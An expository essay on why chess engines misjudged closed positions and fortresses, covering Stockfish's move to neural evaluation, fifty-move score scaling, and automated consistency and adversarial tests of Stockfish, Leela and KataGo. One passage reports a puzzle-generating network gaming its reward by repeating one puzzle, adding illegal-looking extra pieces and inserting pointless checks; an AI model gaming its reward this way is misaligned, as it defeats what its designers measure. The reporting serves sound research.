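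Every added feature also slows the program down. According to the Stockfish project's notes, a 1 per cent change in speed changes an engine's strength by about 1.4 points in one-minute games. A feature for blocked positions that makes the engine 3 per cent slower must therefore add more than four points on average across all test games, and in most of those the pawns never lock. Such a feature could be very useful against Nakamura and still fail this test, so programmers who tuned their engines against other engines had little reason to keep it.

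Programmers had a reason to change their programs before an important match against a person. The Deep Thought and Deep Blue teams did so around their games with Levy, Larsen and Kasparov, but they combined new evaluation terms with a corrected search and faster hardware, so the results don't show how much each change helped.

Changing a program between matches also made old preparation unreliable. Klein writes that Kasparov used Fritz to practise for Deep Blue and to judge what computers could do. Fritz was then known as a "pawn snatcher", good at tactics but weaker than other engines at positional evaluation. Kasparov later accepted that he had been wrong to suspect human help when Deep Blue passed up a chance to win material in the second game. Klein adds that even engines released in 1997 could find Deep Blue's move.

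Wider opening books reduced the chance that an engine would be in an awkward position when its stored moves ran out, as Deep Blue was against Bjarke Kristensen. Hippke judged their effect on results between engines to be small and suspected that it shrank further as engines got better. Uri Blass, another participant in Osterlund's discussion, said that doubling an engine's speed helps less when each program uses its own large book, presumably because some moves then come from the book instead of the engine's own calculation. These comparisons are weak evidence about games against people.

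Contempt, a setting that makes an engine avoid draws, was a response to opponents who tried to draw by blocking the position. It changes how the engine values a draw without helping it evaluate the position more accurately, as Rybka's loss to Nakamura showed. Contempt can also distort measurements of how much an engine gains from speed. In *Elo gain by core doubling*, Stockfish 11 appeared to benefit more than Komodo 14 from extra processor cores, but a participant pointed out that Stockfish had contempt switched on by default and Komodo did not. An engine that avoids draws beats weaker copies of itself more often, which makes the extra cores look more valuable.

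Positional judgement is still hard to write as rules. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models write rules to explain why Stockfish 18 prefers one move to another. Each rule was a short program that returned true or false for any position, and its score was its lowest accuracy across three groups of new positions. The best model averaged 0.17 out of 1 when only asked for rules, and the best result with the researchers' own method was 0.30. These low scores fit the experience of Shredder's author, who asked a strong player for a rule and got none, though explaining a move is a different task from evaluating a position quickly.

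### What learned evaluation changed

AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions without handwritten rules. It labelled each position from its self-play games with the final result of the game, and trained its network to predict that result. If one side locked the centre and won forty moves later, the locked position was labelled a win for that side. The network could therefore learn about consequences too distant for a search from that position to reach. It could learn a winning plan this way only if the plan appeared in the training games. If both sides shuffled behind locked pawns and drew, the position was labelled a draw, and the network learned nothing from that game about plans neither side had tried.

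Strong players noticed the difference in AlphaZero's long plans. Klein describes piece sacrifices that brought no immediate tactical gain and that ordinary engines could not find. Press and Golubev mention that AlphaZero often advances its h-pawn to h6 against a king that has castled on that side. Any engine can search the three moves this takes, but the pawn mainly restricts the king, which may matter only much later. The engine therefore has to count the restricted king as an advantage when it evaluates the position at the end of its search.

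*tcec season 17 sufi* (2020) analyses the April 2020 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, in which Leela, with a learned evaluation, played Stockfish, which still used hand-written rules. The match shows both the promise and the limits of learned evaluation. In game 95 Leela won with Black in a French Defence, an opening that often locks the central pawns. Stockfish had scored the position after the opening as +0.90 for White and Leela as +0.93, so Leela's better result came from the play that followed. In game 16 Leela had White and scored its own position above +1 until move 115. It kept trying to win, missed the draw with a pawn move on move 130, and lost. Rybka had made the same kind of mistake against Nakamura with a hand-written evaluation.

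Stockfish adopted a small neural network with version 12 in September 2020. The network's main inputs record which piece stands on which square. Most moves change only a few of these inputs, so the engine updates the previous calculation instead of repeating all of it. Without this shortcut, a 2023 development version examined 46 per cent fewer positions per second and was about 68 rating points weaker. Later layers of the network combine the inputs in ways that a simple sum cannot, so the value of a rook can depend on where all the pawns are.

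Stockfish 12, which introduced the network, gained 174 Elo points over version 11, the largest gain of any release in the project's comparison of versions 7 to 15, played at five seconds per game. Versions 8 to 11 each gained between 32 and 96 points over the previous version. Computer Chess Index (2026) gives version 12 a gain of 168, 105 and 90 points at its three time limits. In the five-second games, version 11 gained 40 points from 20 per cent more time, which corresponds to about 150 points per doubling. By that measure, the step to version 12 was equivalent to a little more than doubling the old program's speed. In Elo terms, then, the move to learned evaluation brought a smaller gain than a typical decade of hardware progress.

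Only part of this gain came from the network, because the programmers had also improved the search since version 11. The last version with hand-written evaluation, from 30 July 2020, searched about 41 million positions to complete 30 ply from the starting position, half as many as version 11. Stockfish 12, with the network, also searched about 41 million. The network did not make the search tree smaller, at least for this one position, so its contribution probably came from judging positions better.

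In another test, endgame tablebases with up to six pieces added about 16 points to versions 7 to 11, which had hand-written evaluations. They added 7 points to version 12, 11 to version 13 and fewer than 3 to version 15. The network had apparently learned most of the endgame judgement that the tables used to supply.

Learning is hard to separate from speed because engines use search to make the training data, so the network's chess knowledge comes from computation done before the game. According to Stockfish's notes on version 14, the developers trained its network on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish. They also reported that the new network dealt better with large material imbalances, the type of position Nakamura created by giving up both rooks for minor pieces.

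Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025) give a small example of such a trade in *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic*. They trained a network on 5 million positions labelled with Stockfish's win probabilities and let it examine only the three moves it rated best at each step. In 200-game matches against a Stockfish limited to the same depth, the larger version scored 98 points at three ply, 108 at four and 110 at five. At four ply it examined at most 121 positions, while Stockfish averaged 214. This is weak evidence about full-strength engines, because Stockfish is designed to search much deeper than five ply and the network needs far more computation per position.

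Stockfish has since moved entirely to learned evaluation. The developers still used Leela's data for version 16, according to Stockfish, and removed the remaining hand-written evaluation in version 16.1. Stockfish 18 added "threat inputs" to the network. *Stockfish TI is coming* quotes the developers' definition of these as a selection of pairs of pieces on particular squares, so the network receives relations between pieces directly. The newest release in September 2026 was Stockfish 19, whose network drops some redundant threat inputs. The developers measured a gain of up to 44 points over version 18. Leela still uses the AlphaZero design.

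Learned evaluation came too late to explain why people stopped winning, since Stockfish 8 was already rated about 3300 on a single processor core with hand-written rules. But learning may still have removed weaknesses that speed had only made harder to exploit. The rating gains don't show whether it did, because a network that improved play only in open positions could produce the same gains. Kaufman judged that neural engines play closed positions better, but he compared Rybka 3 with Leela, which differed in evaluation, search and computing power, so his comparison can't isolate the effect of learning.

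Search still matters when the evaluation is learned. Klein gives a position from a 1927 game by Max Euwe, later world champion, in which White gains a lasting space advantage by advancing a pawn to d5. Stockfish 12, using its neural network, initially ranks a knight move highest and switches to the pawn move only after searching for some time.

### Closed positions at rising node counts

A clean experiment would test one program on a fixed set of closed positions while increasing the number of positions it searches per move. The last version of Stockfish with hand-written evaluation and the first with a neural network are an unusually good pair for this, because they are only three days apart and their searches should be almost the same.

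The experimenter would choose, say, 200 closed positions in which one plan is clearly right, and 200 open positions that are about as difficult for the engines at a low node count. Both versions would then search every position with 100,000 nodes, 200,000, and so on, doubling about 18 times to reach Deep Blue's 36 billion. The test would count nodes instead of seconds because a neural network takes longer to score a position. A second run with equal time would show whether the network's better judgement makes up for its slower scoring.

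If the hand-written version's errors fall as fast in closed positions as in open ones when it searches more nodes, speed alone was enough to remove the weakness. If its errors in closed positions level off while the neural version keeps improving, learning fixed something that speed did not. To test the programmers' contribution, the experimenter could remove individual rules from the hand-written version, such as those for blocked pawns or attacks on the king, and measure how many more nodes it then needs to find the right plan.

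Jonny's game comes closest to this design among the cases above, because the program stayed the same while its speed rose several hundredfold. But the comparison covers only one position, and Diepeveen didn't report what Jonny would have played at the speeds in between.

It would be hard to decide which answers are right. Closed positions usually contain too many pieces for tablebases, and judging the answers with today's strongest engines would favour the neural version, because those engines learned from similar data. A fairer test would use positions that strong players have analysed for years or that correspondence games have tested repeatedly. The experiment would still measure only whether engines misjudge closed positions. To find out whether people could still win points from the errors, humans would have to play the positions against the engines at each node count.

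## Why engines misjudge fortresses and what it costs them

Closed positions are awkward tests for engines because strong players often disagree about the right answer. Fortresses are an exception, since a person can often prove in a few lines that the weaker side will hold, without a stronger engine to check the answer.

Formally, let F be a set of positions in which the side with more material, the attacker, is to move. F is a fortress if, after any legal move by the attacker from any position in F, either the game is already drawn or the defender has a reply that leads back into F. A defender who starts in F therefore can't be checkmated, because checkmate would leave no reply, and the game must end in a draw. F also has to include the positions that the attacker can reach by giving material away, which is where informal claims of a fortress usually go wrong.

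Mathematicians call this a proof by invariant. The defender keeps one property of the position true, and the proof only has to show that the defender can restore it after every attacking move. The proof's length depends on the number of cases, which is the same for a game of 500 moves as for a game of five.

### A simple fortress

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) includes this position in a set of test puzzles. Capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's.

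```
8  . . . . . k . .
7  . . . . . B p .
6  . . . . . p P .
5  . K . . p P . .
4  . . . . P . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White is to move and has an extra bishop. No pawn can move, because each is blocked by an enemy pawn. The bishop travels on light squares and Black's pawns all stand on dark ones, so only White's king could capture them. The pawn on g7 guards f6, and the pawn on f6 guards e5, so the king would have to take g7 first. To attack g7 it must reach f7, f8, g8, h7 or h8. The g7 pawn guards h6, so the king can only get in through f7 or f8.

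Let F be the positions with White to move in which the pawns stand as shown, White's king is outside those five squares, and Black's king is on e7, e8, f8, g8 or h8. Five cases prove the draw:

- From e7 or e8, Black's king can always go to f8. The bishop can't attack that dark square, and White's king can't get next to it.
- From f8 or g8, every legal king move stays in F, because White's g6 pawn covers f7 and h7. If Black has no legal move, the game is a draw by stalemate. A bishop check on g8 can't be mate, because h8 is always free.
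- From h8, Black goes to g8 if possible and is otherwise stalemated. White's king can enter on f7 or f8 only in this case, and entering produces stalemate at once.

The argument does not depend on how many light-squared bishops White has. Zahavy and colleagues include a version of the position with nine of them, which is still a draw.

A search evaluates the same position by examining lines of play. White is a bishop ahead at the end of almost every line, so the search returns a score of about +3. Some lines end in repetition and score zero, but White can avoid those because the king and bishop have more than a thousand possible arrangements, enough for fifty moves without a repeat. The search can then find the draw only by reaching the fifty-move rule, up to 100 plies away. If the number of positions grew by a factor of 1.7 per ply, as it does for Stockfish 17 from the starting position,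 this would take about 10²³ positions. Reusing stored results reduces that number a good deal when few pieces can move, but no step in the search can establish that White will never make progress. Tablebases don't help because they stop at seven pieces and this position has nine.

### The Penrose position

Roger Penrose, the mathematical physicist, proposed the best-known fortress puzzle in 2017 in order to "learn more about the uniqueness of the human brain".

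```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  p . . . . . . .
6  k p P . . . . .
5  q r p . b . . .
4  r p P . . b . .
3  p P . . . . b .
2  P . . . K . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White is to move and is 29 pawns behind by the usual piece values, but Black's queen, rooks, king and pawns have no legal moves. The king's only empty neighbouring square is b7, which White's c6 pawn guards. Black's three bishops can move, but only on dark squares, while White's king and pawns stand on light ones.

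White therefore moves the king back and forth between e2 and d1. F is the set of positions with Black to move, White's king on d1 or e2, and the pawns and jammed black pieces unmoved. Black can only make bishop moves on dark squares, which can't attack the king, take a pawn or free the jam.

White has seven legal moves in the diagram. The four king moves, all to light squares, draw. The other three, c6–c7 and the two pawn captures of a rook, lose because they let Black's pieces out. An engine that counts material may choose one of the captures because it takes a rook.

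Zahavy and colleagues varied the position and checked the variants on a web version of Stockfish, which runs below full strength. Stockfish scored the position as a draw with one black bishop instead of three, but misjudged it with two. Replacing the queen with a rook changed neither result. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that the engine goes wrong once the material advantage passes some limit. The size of the search tree could also explain the difference, since Black has far fewer moves with one bishop than with two. In a related position, they noted that fewer variations made Stockfish's task easier.

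### Scores that stop rising

*Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) uses this weakness to identify fortresses. In a won position, an engine's score normally rises as it searches deeper, because deeper lines get closer to the win. In a fortress there is no progress to find, so the score should stay high and stop changing.

A rising score matters for play as well as for diagnosis. Rybka 2.1c, the top-rated program of 2006, had a fault in the ending of king and rook against king. When it searched four ply or more, it gave every winning position the same score of 4.92. Guid and Bratko started 100 games from positions where mate takes 16 moves, against a perfect defender. Rybka failed to mate within the fifty-move limit in 19 of them when it searched ten ply. It won every game when it searched only two ply, where its scores still varied. It scored the positions as winning at both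 depths, but at ten ply the identical scores gave it no way to tell which positions were closer to mate.

For the main test, Guid and Bratko took 12 positions that the trainer Mark Dvoretsky had classified as fortresses in his endgame manual. They ran Rybka and Houdini 1.5a, two of the best programs of the time, at every depth from 2 to 20 ply. In all 12 positions, both programs' scores became practically constant beyond some depth. Houdini's scores still varied slightly, but far less than scores normally do in a won position.

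The method can also mistake a winnable position for a fortress. In another of Dvoretsky's positions, White seems unable to get through but wins by sacrificing two of the last three pawns, starting with g3–g4. Rybka's scores for its preferred moves were as flat as in a real fortress, and it didn't recommend the pawn move even at 30 ply. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, g3–g4 became its first choice at 17 ply. Its score had been rising at much shallower depths, while still below the others. They therefore advise players who see a flat score to check all the moves for one whose score is rising.

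Twelve positions are too few to show how often the method fails, and Guid and Bratko call for a larger test. They recommend the method mainly for correspondence chess, where a player has days to examine a position with the engine.

### Positions with a proven value

Guid and Bratko relied on Dvoretsky's verdicts. Mhalla and Prost had a firmer standard in *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2018), where they proved that a whole game, Gardner's minichess, is a draw. It is played on a five-by-five board, each side has a king, queen, rook, bishop, knight and five pawns, and there are about 9 × 10¹⁸ legal positions. Their proof gives a complete drawing strategy for each side and is short enough for a person to check.

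The proof is short because the pawns are exchanged or locked almost immediately. In one line the players trade queens after four moves, and White then only has to move the king between e2 and f2. If Black gives up a knight for a pawn, White's knight recaptures and the position stays closed.

Mhalla and Prost did most of the analysis with a version of Stockfish adapted to the small board. It gave scores of up to +6 in some fully equal positions. A few errors would not be surprising, since Stockfish's evaluation was designed for the ordinary board, but they write that the same errors occur there too. They don't say how often.

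### What neural networks changed

Zahavy and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. Their 53-position Penrose set consists of two positions by Penrose, variations on them, and other fortresses and blocked positions, some from Guid and Bratko's work. A program had to predict the result, with a loss counted as 0, a draw as ½ and a win as 1, and it passed if it came within a quarter of a point.

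They tested AlphaZero alongside a team of ten AlphaZero players that share one network. An extra input tells the network which player it is playing as, and nine of the ten earn a reward during training for putting their pieces on different squares from the others. Each player searches the position, and a rule picks the player whose search looks most trustworthy. The table converts the percentages into average numbers of positions solved. The shorter search was two minutes per move for the conventional engines and a million simulations for AlphaZero. The longer one was 20 minutes or 100 million simulations.

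| Program | Solved out of 53, shorter search | Solved out of 53, longer search |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 16 | 17 |
| Stockfish 15 | 22 | 30 |
| Crystal 4.1 | 29 | 31 |
| AlphaZero | 22 | 24 |
| Team of ten, one player chosen by rule | 22 | 26 |
| Team of ten, any player correct | 23 | 29 |

With ten times as much thinking time, Stockfish 8, which has a hand-written evaluation, gave one more correct answer, while Stockfish 15, which has a neural network, gave eight more. This supports the design view, since extra time alone barely helped the old evaluation. But the two versions also differ in their search, so the network may not account for the whole difference. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with added code for detecting fortresses, had its largest advantage in the shorter search, and with 20 minutes per move Stockfish 15 nearly matched it.

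The absolute scores are poor. By the published solutions, 46 of the 53 positions are draws, so a program that always answered "draw" would have scored 46, at least 15 more than any engine in the table. The set's compilers chose positions to fool computers, and some of the positions could never arise in a game, so the set does not represent ordinary chess.

The benefit of the team is uncertain too. The last row counts a position as solved if any of ten attempts was right, but without knowing the answer, nobody could tell which attempt to trust. With the rule for choosing a player, the team solved about two more positions than AlphaZero in the longer search and no more in the shorter one. Zahavy and colleagues do report that the team solved two of the hardest Penrose positions.

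They also studied why the puzzles are hard, using a weaker AlphaZero, trained with less computation, that solved only about two of the 53. In the Penrose position, this network spread its probabilities evenly over the legal moves and predicted a win, and the search then changed the prediction to a loss. When the researchers started half of its training games from puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions, it solved 51. It solved all 53 after further changes, the last of which was to start some of those games with up to 80 quiet plies already on the fifty-move counter. Those games could start as few as 20 plies from a forced draw, so the network quickly learned that neither side could break through.

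Training on some fortresses helped a program solve similar ones, but helped much less with unfamiliar ones. A program trained on 36 randomly chosen positions solved 15 of the remaining 17, which were often variations on ones it had practised. When the 17 test positions were the Penrose diagram and its variations, a program trained only on the other 36 solved two. The network had apparently learned particular walls instead of the general idea of a wall. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that there is nothing "incomputable" about the puzzles, and that the difficulty lies in exploring enough and generalising to unfamiliar positions.

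In a 2021 study, the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested several Leela networks on fortresses and altered versions of them. After a million simulations, the best network still missed some. The search had often barely explored the right move, and it did better when he made it explore several candidate moves.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game from a 2023–24 computer championship in which Leela reached a lost position against Stockfish but built a fortress. At one point only the king move to g7 held the draw. The paper's largest network gave that move a probability of 92.8 per cent from a single evaluation of the position, and put the chance of a draw at 76.3 per cent. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and scored its own side at +7, which normally means a near-certain win. Its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, and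 the game was drawn.

Monroe and Chalmers trained the networks and picked the examples, so the game shows that a large network can recognise a fortress that Stockfish misses, but not how often this happens. Their other main example is a game in which Leela, playing Black, advanced a pawn to b4 and trapped Stockfish's rook on b3. Stockfish's score turned negative only several moves later, after it had searched hundreds of millions of positions, and Leela won. To check whether their own network had recognised the trap, they removed the white pawn on b2 that made it work, and the probability the network gave the advance fell from 37 to under 5 per cent.

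Stockfish has gone through several versions since these tests, and there seems to be no published count of how versions 18 and 19 do on the same positions. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of draws in top-level chess, reports that players sometimes doubted engines in closed positions until Stockfish 12, whose neural network "almost entirely removed that doubt". This describes players' trust in engines for opening preparation, where the recommended move matters more than the score. An engine can find the best move and still score a dead draw at +3. Stockfish 15 still misjudged the old examples in 2023, and its successors probably misjudge at least some of them.

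### How Stockfish uses the fifty-move counter

Programmers have long known that an engine can shuffle its pieces at an evaluation of +3 until the fifty-move rule ends the game. One remedy is to shrink the score as the fifty-move counter rises. Nicolet (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20190915-2337*, describes a change to Stockfish that did this for its endgame scores and names fortresses as a reason. The change was part of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, which the developers removed entirely in 2023, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025).

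The current code applies the same idea to the whole score. syzygy (2025), in *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?*, a discussion on the TalkChess forum, quotes the line. If v is the score and c is the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move, the engine uses

v × (1 − c/212)

The divisor has varied slightly between versions. The engine keeps 76 per cent of its score after 50 quiet plies, 62 per cent after 80, and 53 per cent after 99. At ply 100 the game is drawn. A fortress with a raw score of +7 would therefore still show about +3.7 at ply 99, which explains why users see large advantages when the counter stands at 80 or 90.

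The formula lowers the score without detecting the fortress, and it can also make the engine break the position open sooner. Even without the formula, an engine four pawns ahead would give up a pawn to avoid a draw. With the formula, once c passes 53, continued shuffling scores less than the +3 that would remain after the break. The break therefore scores higher from about the 27th quiet move, long before the search can reach the draw. Nicolet noticed a small effect of this kind in the middlegame, where the 2019 version would "panic a little bit".

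Another engine author, Ras, described a steeper version in the same TalkChess discussion. His engine starts reducing the score after 40 quiet plies and brings it down to 10 per cent at ply 100. He wants to avoid "some dumb reset move" just before the limit, and he says the choice is more about style than rating points.

Repetition needs special treatment too. In 2019 Stockfish randomly added or subtracted one unit, the smallest step on its internal scale, when it scored a draw. *Why does stockfish randomise draw evaluations?* (konsolas, 2019) quotes the explanation in the code, that this helps the engine to "avoid 3fold-blindness". Neither device detects that a wall can't be broken.

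### What a misjudged fortress costs

An engine loses points from a wrong evaluation only if it gets a worse result than the one available. A fortress is a draw, so a single error about one loses at most half a point, and losing a whole point takes two errors.

| What the engine does | Available result | Actual result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defends a fortress with a wrong score but good moves | Draw | Draw | 0 |
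| Attacks a fortress it could not avoid, and shuffles | Draw | Draw | 0 |
| Wins material by a trade that lets the opponent build a fortress | Win | Draw | ½ |
| Misses the only breakthrough | Win | Draw | ½ |
| Defends a worse position and misses the way into a fortress | Draw | Loss | ½ |
| Attacks a fortress and opens it rather than accept a draw | Draw | Loss | ½ |
| Trades into a fortress, then opens it | Win | Loss | 1 |

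Misjudging a fortress often doesn't change the result. In the simple fortress above, almost any sequence of king moves holds, so a defending engine that evaluates its position as three pawns behind will still draw.

Arshak Petrosian turned a win into a draw against László Hazai by capturing the queen that Hazai offered. Guid and Bratko found that the leading programs of their day all made the same capture. After the main line that follows, Rybka scored White's queen against Black's bishop at between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20, although White could not make progress. Dvoretsky gives a slow win for White before the capture, in which White leaves the black queen alone, brings the king to a4 and the knight round to b3, and wins the pawn on a5. That plan gains no material quickly, whereas the capture gets a score of almost +7 even though it gives up the win.

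A defending engine can miss a fortress for the same reason. Zahavy and colleagues' collection of harder puzzles includes a position by William Rudolph in which White has two bishops against two rooks and a bishop, with eight pawns on each side. White draws by giving up both bishops with five checks in a row:

1.Ba4+ Kxa4 2.b3+ Kb5 3.c4+ Kc6 4.d5+ Kd7 5.e6+ Kxd8 6.f5

White's pawns now form an unbroken chain from a2 to h3, and each one blocks a black pawn. Black is two rooks and a bishop ahead but can't get through. The line is only 11 ply long, so any modern engine can search to its end. But an engine that evaluates by counting material scores the final position at about −13, against −7 for doing nothing, so it rejects the line. The collection has 15 puzzles, not all of them fortresses, and Stockfish 15 solved about half of them with 20 minutes per move.

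An engine's worst mistake with a fortress is to open it instead of accepting the draw, because the engine can then lose a game that was safe, as Rybka did against Nakamura. Zahavy and colleagues give an extreme example among their Penrose variations, in which White also has a bishop. With White's king on e2 the position is a draw, but Black has to play accurately. If Black lets the king reach c8, White can force mate in five, even though Stockfish's score still favours Black.

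These losses are too small to matter much when programmers tune engines against other engines. If an engine loses half a point to a fortress error in one game out of 200, fixing the error adds less than two rating points between equal opponents, and a 2 per cent loss of speed would cancel that gain.

A person who is losing to a much stronger engine gains half a point by reaching a fortress, as Mackenzie did against Fritz. An ideal opponent gains much less when an engine misjudges fortresses. If chess is a draw with best play, such an opponent can draw without a fortress, so the engine loses nothing by shuffling in front of one. To score more than half a point per game, the opponent has to make the engine lose, either by getting it to open a fortress it should leave closed or by reaching a position where the engine has to build a fortress to survive and doesn't.

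## Automated attacks on strong engines

People rarely find a way to make a strong engine lose, but programs can try far more positions than people can. In chess, researchers have used programs to look for contradictions in an engine's scores and to generate positions that are hard for it. In Go, they have also trained programs to beat a particular engine over whole games.

### Contradictions in an engine's scores

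Nobody can check by hand whether a superhuman engine has scored an ordinary middlegame correctly. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, got round this by comparing positions that must have the same value under the rules of chess. If an engine gives them clearly different scores, at least one score is wrong, although the comparison can't show which. They used four checks:

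- Colour swap: exchange the two sides' positions, so that the player to move faces the same situation with the other colour.
- Rotation and reflection: turn or mirror the board. This changes nothing if there are no pawns and nobody can castle, because only pawns and castling give the board a direction.
- Forced move: if a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after it.
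- Recommended move: if the engine plays the move it thinks best, its score should barely change.

The checks ran on Leela, which searched 400 nodes per position. Its scores run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a gap of 0.5 equals a quarter of a point in the expected result. The rotation check used 200,000 randomly generated positions with four pieces a side and no pawns. The other three checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games.

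| Check on Leela | Gap above 0.05 | Gap above 0.25 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colour swap | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Most of these contradictions would not make Leela play worse. A wrong score before a forced move can't lead to a bad choice, because Leela has only one option. A wrong score for a rotated board matters only if it makes the engine pick a worse move. The recommended-move check is closest to real play, since it follows the move that Leela would make. It found a gap above 0.5 in about 120 of the 400,000 positions. Even then the move may have been fine, and Leela's score may have shown one move late that the position was already lost.

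In at least one case, Leela recommended a move that would lose the game. In a position from a master game, it gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and suggested moving a rook to e8, which allowed White a mating attack. After the move, it put Black's chance at zero. The position had arisen from the normal start, but in a game between two people, and there is no evidence that an opponent could have led Leela into it.

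A search of 400 nodes is also very small compared with the million simulations in AlphaZero's shorter fortress test. Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search. Gaps above 0.25 appeared in 11.2 per cent of positions when Leela evaluated a single node, 0.5 per cent at 100 nodes, 0.2 per cent at 400 and 0.03 per cent at 3,200. On logarithmic scales, the failure rate falls in a nearly straight line as the search grows. If that trend continued to a million nodes, only one or two positions in a million would fail, so a sample of 400,000 might well contain none. But a million nodes is about 300 times the largest search they tested, and the failure rate could level off long before that point.

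Random sampling is a poor way to find rare faults, so they also used a program that bred positions. It started with 1,000 random pawnless positions and scored each by how much Leela's evaluation changed when the board was upside down. It kept the worst cases, swapped pieces between them, made small random changes and repeated this for up to 20 generations. With Leela at 1,600 nodes, gaps above 0.5 appeared in 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of the positions in three runs, compared with 0.05 per cent for random sampling. That is four to ten times as many large errors, as one would expect if the hidden-fault view is right. The positions are legal, but a game would almost never reach one, and a changed score does not show that Leela would lose from there.

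### What extra search removes

Fluri and colleagues ran the same checks on Stockfish 15.1, which could still use either its neural network or the old hand-written rules. They adjusted the number of nodes each version searched per move until it scored about 50 per cent against Leela at 400 nodes. The neural version needed about 81,000 nodes, which a modern home computer can search in a fraction of a second, and the hand-written version needed about 4.1 million.

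| Stockfish 15.1 version | Nodes | Recommended move: gap above 0.5 | Rotation and reflection: gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 81,000 | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Hand-written rules | 4.1 million | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Hand-written rules | 81,000 | 1.2% | 6.9% |

At equal playing strength, Stockfish was inconsistent less often with its older evaluation than with its neural one, because it searched 50 times as many positions. When both versions searched the same number of positions, the older one was about as inconsistent on recommended moves and much more inconsistent on rotated boards. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that consistency depends more on the amount of search than on the quality of the evaluation. Stockfish's percentages can't be compared with Leela's, because Stockfish scores any large enough advantage as a certain win, which produces bigger gaps between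 its evaluations.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test of Stockfish by Méndez and colleagues, who used more than 40,000 positions. They compared each position with symmetric and colour-swapped versions of itself and found differences too large to ignore in every type of comparison. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, which means checking whether a program's answers to related questions are consistent.

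Martin and colleagues then repeated the experiment and found the same differences under the original conditions, which included a search of only 10 ply. When they searched deeper, used positions from real games and tried other versions of Stockfish, the engine was far more consistent. For each position there was a depth beyond which the differences disappeared. Stockfish normally searches past 10 ply almost at once and soon replaces the scores affected by these faults, so they would hardly ever lose it a game. Hu and colleagues still had to allow for the faults in 2025, when they used Stockfish 16.1 at 10 ply as a reference for testing language models. They discarded any rotated pair whose two Stockfish scores differed by more than 0.8 of a pawn.

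These results support the strength view for one type of error. They are much weaker evidence about closed positions, because an engine can misjudge those consistently. Fritz 9 scored Mackenzie's blocked position at 2.6 pawns for White, and it would probably score the colour-swapped version at 2.6 pawns for Black. If White shuffles a rook, the score stays about the same, so the position passes the recommended-move check too. An engine could therefore pass all four checks and still misjudge every locked position that Levy or Nakamura would have aimed for.

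### Positions generated to be hard for Stockfish

A program can also look for positions in which an engine goes wrong at first. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* to make enjoyable puzzles. They trained a neural network with about 200 million parameters to generate chess positions, using 4.4 million puzzles from the chess site Lichess, which had taken them from its users' games and checked each with Stockfish at 40 million nodes.

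They then improved the network by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good outputs. An illegal position scored minus two and an ordinary legal one scored zero. A position scored one if its best move was far better than any other and was counter-intuitive. The measure of counter-intuitiveness depended mainly on how deep Stockfish had to search before it first found the move it chose at the end of its longest search. A smaller term counted against solutions that capture material, since people look at captures first.

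The share of generated positions that met both conditions rose from 0.22 to 2.5 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent for the Lichess puzzles themselves. An engine that missed the solution in such a position would often lose half a point or a whole one, because the alternatives are much worse. But an engine misses it only if it stops searching too early. In one published example, White gives up both rooks and wins with the queen and bishop, and Stockfish finds the idea after a moment.

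This method can't find a position that defeats Stockfish at full strength, because Stockfish's longest search supplies the correct answer. If Stockfish preferred the same wrong move at every depth, the program would treat that move as correct and the position as easy. A blocked draw that Stockfish scores at +3 would also earn no reward if several moves kept the same score. To find these errors, the reward would have to come from a source other than Stockfish, such as a tablebase or a proof that a wall can't be broken.

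The training went wrong in three ways. At first the network found one puzzle that earned the reward and produced it repeatedly, so the researchers rewarded only positions that differed enough from earlier ones. It also put extra pieces on the board, such as a third knight, in more than 30 per cent of its positions until the researchers stopped rewarding such positions. And it made some positions harder for engines by letting the defender give a series of pointless checks, which postpone the result without changing it, as the pawn move did in Berliner's example of the trapped bishop. This is the horizon effect, which the automated search had found again in a modern engine.

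Most of the generated positions look as if they could come from a game, because the researchers penalised the network for straying too far from the Lichess puzzles. Eight strong players rated the automatically selected puzzles 2.28 out of 3 for realism, against 2.53 for the Lichess puzzles. But the network generates positions without the moves leading to them, so its puzzles don't show whether an opponent could steer Stockfish into such a position.

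### Adding meaningless stones in Go

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, tried to fool game programs by slightly changing a position. They tested Go on the full 19-by-19 board and NoGo, a small game in which captures are illegal, but not chess.

The attack took positions from recorded Go games and added one or two stones that made no difference to the result. A strong version of KataGo, running 800 simulations, judged whether the stones were meaningless. The attack succeeded in a game if, in at least one position, the engine under test found a good move originally but chose a losing one after the stones were added.

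In a test on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, the attack succeeded against KataGo in every game when KataGo used 25 simulations, and in 13 games when it used 50. This is less alarming than it sounds, because each game offered about 600,000 altered positions and one bad move among them counted as a success. A typical turn also has about 150 legal moves, so 50 simulations are too few to try each move even once.

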